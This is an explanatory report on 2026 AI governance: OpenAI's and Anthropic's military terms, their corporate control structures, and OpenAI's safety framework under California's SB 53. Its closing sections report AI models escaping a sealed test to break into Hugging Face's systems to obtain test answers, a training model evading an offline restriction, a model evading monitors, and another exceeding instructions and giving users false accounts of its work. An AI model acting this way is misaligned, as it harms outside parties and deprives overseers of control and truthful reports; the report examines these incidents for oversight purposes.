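OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also says the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording on surveillance.

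| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", with conditions |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
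| Monitoring by the developer | None of the military's requests | Its own filters, on a cloud service, with cleared staff involved |

Anthropic's limit on weapons is stricter than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's clause applies only where an existing rule already requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the clause would still apply if the Pentagon later loosened them. It also says its models could not power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud. OpenAI's approach is stronger on enforcement, because the company can look for breaches itself.

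OpenAI's approach also undermines the Pentagon's explanation for the designation. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but Lin found that Anthropic had no means of doing so. OpenAI can update the filters it runs on the live system, so it has more technical control over a deployed model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted that control from a company that had agreed to its general wording, which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who set the terms than about who could interfere.

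OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

### Staff, customers and other supporters

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a separate brief in the appeals court.

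Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The company still grew quickly, and the appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. This growth does not prove that the measures were harmless, because Lin had suspended many of them in March. It also does not show that customers admired the refusal, since many simply needed a good model.

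Supporters and opponents filed 15 briefs in the appeals case, according to Anthropic's petition. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and investors. Technology trade associations also supported it, partly because their members feared similar treatment. The company had some conservative support too. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the designation "plain old bullying". The views of organised groups like these are poor evidence of wider public opinion.

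### The objection that the limits were too weak

Anthropic's limits permitted far too much for people who oppose all military AI. Google DeepMind staff who voted to unionise wanted their employer to stop supplying the American military. But Anthropic was proud to have been the first leading developer on the government's classified networks. It allowed Claude to help plan operations and analyse intelligence, and its surveillance limit protected only Americans.

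The weapons limit also allowed Claude to contribute to lethal decisions as long as a human made the final choice. That safeguard depends on the human having enough time and information to disagree, and Anthropic could not see enough to judge whether they did. Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He meant to reassure the Pentagon, but a critic of the war could reasonably read the statement as an admission that Anthropic would not intervene.

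After the designation, Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the transition required, because American forces were in the middle of major combat operations. Anthropic's refusal was therefore not a protest against the use of its models in war. This makes the government's description of Anthropic as hostile harder to believe, but it also gives opponents of military AI little reason to see the company as an ally.

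### What the refusal changed

Anthropic kept its two limits and accepted the loss of the Pentagon as a customer, rather than changing the disputed practice or trying to contain the objection with a committee or a consultation. This is better evidence of a binding commitment than Google's 2018 pledge. But a supplier's limits apply only to its own product, so people worried about the Pentagon using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons gained no new way to prevent it. The Pentagon can now buy models from companies that accept its general terms, and whether it uses them for these purposes depends on those contracts, its own policies and Congress.

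Anthropic's standing with the administration's leaders collapsed, although other officials continued to work with it on Mythos. Its standing rose among many civil liberties groups and AI researchers, including some researchers who worked for its rivals. The company lost influence over military AI while its commercial power grew, so it could survive a refusal that might have ruined a smaller developer. Smaller contractors will probably focus more on the designation than on Anthropic's recovery. If the appeals ruling stands, they will have a strong reason to drop their own restrictions before the Pentagon asks.

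## Who controls the company: OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's executives refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and delayed a model that November. People who fear that executives will one day choose profit instead want someone else to be able to overrule them. OpenAI's founders gave that power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic's created a trust that elects directors. Both companies have since changed these structures as they raised money, and OpenAI nearly ended the nonprofit's control.

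### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically, only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

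OpenAI's founders concluded that they could not compete on donations. In 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries, which sold equity to investors and gave it to staff. It capped investors' returns. The highest cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million under that cap could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the group, and OpenAI advised investors to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

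| Date | What happened | Who had the power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a charity | Its board, though it relied on Musk for funding |
| 2019 | The charity sets up a capped-profit subsidiary | The same board, which now needed investors, staff with equity and soon Microsoft |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | Staff and Microsoft |
| December 2024 | OpenAI plans to end the nonprofit's control | The board could propose this, but two attorneys general could oppose it |
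| May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control | The attorneys general, under pressure from campaigners |
| October 2025 | The subsidiary becomes a public benefit corporation and the cap disappears | The nonprofit's board, within terms agreed with the attorneys general |

### A board that could not make its decision stick

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to resign en masse and move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

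*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who are essential to a company and also own a share of its future profits. OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares. A share sale completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Microsoft had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing. Altman had once said that if Microsoft cut off its servers, OpenAI's work would effectively stop.

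This account is partly speculation, according to the chapter it comes from. Employees may also have trusted Altman more than the directors, who had told them little about their reasons. In Weber's terms, the staff followed Altman's charismatic authority rather than the board's legal authority. On either explanation, the founders had protected the board from shareholders, but the pressure came from people whose work and computers the company needed every day.

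### The campaign against the 2024 plan

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake in it. Under this plan, the nonprofit would become a well-funded charity that no longer controlled the company.

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter, but the law lets them decide how. Members of the public cannot sue over how the directors strike that balance, and courts rarely second-guess the directors when shareholders sue. Scholars therefore doubt that this corporate form does much to restrain directors who want to put profit first.

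In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, arguing that it would remove the safeguards that made the company answer to a charitable mission. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned separately. It was more concerned with the charity's assets, and wanted California's attorney general to make sure the public received their full value.

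These groups had no power over OpenAI, but they were addressing officials who did. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of those states supervise charities. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

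While defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI was asking for his private messages about California's AI bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the criticism, and pointed out that Encode had backed him in court. Encode denied taking money from Musk. A company sued by a rival may reasonably ask who is helping him, but messages about a state bill had little to do with that question, and a small charity must pay lawyers to respond to a subpoena.

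### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report the campaign published in September, reviews each one. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release.

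The campaigners think the most important concession is a rule in the corporation's charter that requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making decisions on safety and security. In those decisions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI $2 billion. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger to the public. OpenAI's directors must disregard it if the decision is about safety. They could still argue, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause, that a delay would harm the mission by letting less careful rivals move ahead. The rule therefore might not stop them from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as being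 about safety and security.

The opponents also lost the cap on investors' returns, and with it the nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap. The campaigners call the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but say it preserved the nonprofit's most important responsibility.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to profit from its technology. He had helped fund the nonprofit, but he also owned a competing AI company that would have benefited from a ruling that held OpenAI back.

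The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. In September the nonprofit still held the shares that let it appoint directors, Altman still sat on both boards, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The trial was more useful to other critics because it made the people who supervise OpenAI answer questions under oath.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's structure restrains the company, although Kolter did not say how long the delays were or what had worried the committee. Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research,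 he replied that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

### The first year under the agreements

The campaign's September report gives a verdict on each of the 20 commitments.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit appoints the directors; the safety committee can delay a release |
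| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual right of approval; OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions; the nonprofit has enough staff and resources; most directors are independent |
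| Not yet due | 2 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board; the corporation publishes an annual report on its mission |

Campaigners could confirm only five of the commitments. "Presumed compliant" mostly means they had seen no sign of a breach, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its powers or the agreement on what resources the nonprofit receives.

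The campaigners' doubts about the mission-only rule come mainly from an incident in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and decided that they did not need to stop the test. The campaigners could not establish whether anybody had told the safety committee. The incident is good evidence of poor judgement, but it does not show that the directors put shareholders first, which the rule forbids, because they may not have considered the matter at all.

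The point about staff is easier to support. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that anyone at the nonprofit oversees the corporation full time. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Nine of its ten directors also sit on the corporation's board. By the campaigners' count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

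OpenAI's side of the argument has to come from its testimony and announcements. Kolter described a committee that uses its powers without obstruction. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training work and promised new safeguards. It has also appointed experienced people to lead the nonprofit's grantmaking, which it expected to reach at least $1 billion within a year. The campaigners acknowledge most of this. They opposed the restructuring, so they are not neutral, and Calvin is one of the report's five signatories. But OpenAI could settle several of their questions by publishing documents it already has.

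### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, said it would bring together experts in AI and ethics and give them the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board.

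Anthropic's board chose the original trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms. The early members included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. All four are distinguished, but none made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body".

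The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and its hold on the board is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, shortly before the company went public, the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors but had left one seat vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive holding the casting vote in a tie.

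The new arrangement has a similar weakness. The trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. This account comes from Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated digest of a CTV News report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* supports part of it, reporting that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If the digest is right, the trust can fill three seats freely but needs the founders' agreement to fill the one that would give it a majority.

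### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October in order to go public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
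| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not elect | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the majority of the board, and little else | No |

Class F is a single share, and any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Selling more stock does not dilute it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share expires once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

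The founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, and by a rough calculation they own a tenth of the company together. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and still 50.1 per cent of the votes. Each would also keep stock worth around $4 billion at the price Anthropic set for its listing, so the pledge reduces their financial interest in the company's success but still leaves it large.

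According to the trust's designers, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which they called "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post that quotes this description, objected that Anthropic had not said how large the majority must be. The trust agreement is still not public. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

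That would be an odd result, given that employees with valuable shares, acting with a founder, defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. At Anthropic, the same kind of group would have a lawful way to defeat the board.

### Faith in the founders

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported the fear that investors would use their votes against the trust. That fear is largely unfounded, since the filing warns buyers of Class A stock that they will generally be unable to affect any vote. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) then made the opposite complaint, that public shareholders have no voice and must have faith that seven people will always do the right thing.

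Anthropic answers in its filing that these people are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. The seven have worked together for more than five years, and power shared among them is safer than power held by one person, as at SpaceX. Anthropic has also planned for their departure. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could replace only about a third of them at a time.

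The founders' record gives this answer some weight, because they gave up Pentagon business to keep a promise. But the answer relies on their character, and outsiders cannot test whether the next decision will be as principled. If it is not, only the trust could do much about it. The trust itself faces little accountability. Only the company and large stockholders can sue the trustees, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

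OpenAI's structure is stronger on this point. Because its founders started with a charity, two elected officials can hold the company to its agreements, though the founders probably did not intend this. A regulator can enforce the law against Anthropic, but no public official is responsible for checking whether its trust is fulfilling its purpose.

### Does money always win?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social aims over time. They argue that this can happen even when shareholders are decent. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent a company from doing harm, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of affecting the outcome when a ruthless bidder offers to buy it. Refusing the bid is then worth about 10 cents to her. If the bidder offers her a $50 premium, she sells, and so do other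 shareholders like her. Directors who know this and want to keep their jobs act ruthlessly before a bidder can replace them. Many directors also believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize profit.

Anthropic has adopted a strong form of the remedies Hart and Zingales suggested, such as unequal voting rights, so no bidder can take control by buying its public shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this is not enough, because superstakeholders will push AI companies towards profit even if shareholders cannot.

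OpenAI's history fits that argument closely up to the end of 2024. Staff and Microsoft defeated the board, directors with business backgrounds replaced most of those who had dismissed Altman, and the company then proposed to free itself from the nonprofit. In May 2025 it dropped that proposal, which the argument does not explain, since the superstakeholders had as much money at stake as before. OpenAI gave way to attorneys general because they do not need its shares, jobs or computers. The reversal therefore supports the chapter's closing advice, that citizens should not leave the problem to private arrangements, better than it supports the chapter's prediction. Investors did, however, get the cap on their returns removed.

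The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It withdrew its promise to pause because of competition, which looks like drift, but it also refused the Pentagon and postponed a model, both to its own disadvantage. We can't infer much about the trust from these decisions, because executives made them and there is no public record of the trustees opposing any of them. Employees still hold valuable stock. Amazon and Google have no votes, but Anthropic needs computing power, and thezvi puts its spending commitments for it at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of that size give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling, whatever its voting rules are. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

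Older examples are somewhat encouraging. Foundations own large companies in several European countries, and researchers have found that these firms are reasonably profitable and tend to keep to their missions. They do best when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI doesn't meet the first condition because its boards overlap almost completely. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but because they serve one-year terms, they may not come to think of themselves as owners.

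Like Davis's iron law, the thesis gives no date by which its prediction should come true. So far, commercial pressure has reshaped both structures without destroying either, and it has been clearly defeated only once, by the state.

### Who can now say no

The opponents of OpenAI's plan got more than most objectors do. They kept the nonprofit in control, and their campaign produced terms that public officials can enforce. That addressed the conflict over who governs the company, at least formally. It did less for people who want to know how the power is used. The campaigners cannot read all of the agreements, and they cannot enforce them without persuading the attorneys general to act.

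No comparable campaign forced a change at Anthropic. The founders designed the trust and later their own controlling share, and they explained both in public. The trust could still become a real restraint, but for now it leaves most decisions with the people who were already making them.

OpenAI satisfied the two attorneys general enough that they let it restructure, but it did not win over the campaigners, and its subpoenas to critics made that harder. Anthropic's investors seem untroubled. They paid a record $81.3 billion for shares with almost no influence, according to Hindustan Times. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company reserved up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. Some investors may admire the founders' principles and others may expect the shares to rise, but the two groups will be hard to tell apart until a decision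 by the founders or the trust costs them money.

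## OpenAI's safety framework under legal and public pressure in 2026

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it relies on the company's managers to tell it how dangerous a model is. The managers judge this under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. In 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the framework, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI gave a model the framework's highest danger rating for the first time.

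### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All the disputes of 2026 were about cyberattacks.

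| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| During development | OpenAI applies security controls | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
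| Before release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same, and the safeguards must also work during development |

The halt is less demanding than it sounds. Read literally, it ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which could mean only writing them down. OpenAI must then apply them, but it decides whether they are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that its sections on safeguards generally do not state how certain the company must be that the safeguards work.

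An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board oversees these decisions through the safety committee, and only the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause stricter than matching the competition, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

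### How SB 53 made the framework a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than a set amount of computing. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and make sure staff follow the rules. They must also review the framework every year and publish a report with each new model.

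The law requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they have written and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in about that much every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a single fine would matter mostly because it would publicly establish that the company had broken its word.

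### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed Anthropic deleting its White House pledges, alleged that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

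The disagreement is over one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI promised that a model with High cyber ability would have protections against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. The entry lists no exceptions. In the next column, which explains the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model with High cyber ability could undermine the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

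The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column and found no sign that OpenAI had applied the protections. OpenAI read the columns together and argued that it needed the protections only for a model with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that he did not find the text ambiguous.

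OpenAI's reading is defensible, because a model that cannot act for long on its own has less opportunity to evade its controls. But OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but applied safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. The company also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it accepted indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to add the disputed protections.

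The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint therefore produced no public ruling on what the row meant.

### What the state can enforce

A prosecutor could easily prove that a company had published no framework or had missed its own deadline. A breach in the Codex case would be harder to prove, because California would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread a table it wrote itself. OpenAI knows what it meant by the table and holds most of the evidence about the model.

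SB 53 also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. The state can check whether a developer kept a promise to have an outside laboratory test every High model at least 30 days before release, but almost any arrangement would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" outside testing. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise, which would give the company the kind of influence over the law's content that Edelman described.

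In May 2026 OpenAI separated its legal duties from its broader promises. It designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law. The new framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but the new framework contains no promise to halt development. It requires OpenAI to withhold a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go beyond the law.

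This arrangement is reasonably justified, because a company that risks a fine for every promise beyond the legal minimum may stop making such promises. But under it, California can probably no longer penalise OpenAI for breaking the promise to halt unless the company also makes misleading statements about its safety. Anthropic had also adopted a separate compliance framework.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

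GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the two models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. They targeted Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face later counted more than 17,000 hostile actions over several days. The models also took control of a machine on another firm's network and accessed four other services. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. This account comes from a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 3 August. The letter draws on press coverage and Hugging Face's technical report.

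Politico found that the intrusion did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion.

Critics argued that OpenAI should already have halted development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Calvin, Wildeford and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who all thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Johnston admitted that the definition left room for argument, since it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and outsiders did not know how severe these were. The definition also requires many well-defended targets, unless the model devised a new kind of attack. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It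 later said that Astra, a different model, was the first it had designated as Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to either model in the intrusion.

OpenAI could less easily reuse its reply from the Codex dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. That looks like long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading they needed protections against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of models with tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion, but it had been testing the models without them.

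### The attorneys general's demands

The 15 officials who signed the letter said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, but they did not accuse it of breaking its framework. They told it to preserve 11 categories of evidence, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it had them under control. None of the signatories were from California, which enforces SB 53, or Delaware, whose attorney general shares supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit.

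These laws give the states leverage however OpenAI words its promises. But stopping the tests would make the framework harder to apply, because OpenAI needs them to find out whether a model has reached High or Critical. Under the demand, though, OpenAI could resume the tests once they were safe.

### Astra, from a slowdown to a release

Four days after the letter, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says Astra took no part in the intrusion. The company paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, extended monitoring to all tasks the model performed with tools, and invited government agencies to test it.

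On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. After the intrusion it had stopped some research uses of its models. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the changes brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

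By August 2026, OpenAI's safety framework had not kept up with its models. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical capability level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion and run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

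OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and soon afterwards to paying customers, but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model, although the tests were different.

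### Another escape and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got past a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This response was far better than in July, when another company rather than OpenAI discovered the problem. But it was slower than OpenAI's August procedure seems to require, since staff should pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

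On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes exceeded its instructions without asking permission and gave users false accounts of what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, although it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

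OpenAI expected to preserve part of its investment in GPT-6.1 Astra by using the model's base for further training and later models in the series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the year's known incidents had happened in internal testing, so cancelling the public release removed only part of the danger. By then OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites.

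### What the framework required

| Step in 2026 | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Stop some research uses of models after the intrusion | Not on OpenAI's ratings, though critics thought a full halt was due |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Arguably for Astra; not for models below Critical |
| Announce on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | No; OpenAI had promised to publish results only for major releases |
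| Pause Astra work that lacked the new controls | Yes; a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
| Hold the largest training run until 28 August | Probably, since it was for future versions of Astra |
| Strengthen safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Stop training and testing after the September escape | Unclear, because OpenAI did not publish a rating for the model involved |
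| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently not; OpenAI cited its own standards for alignment and did not say that the framework barred a release |

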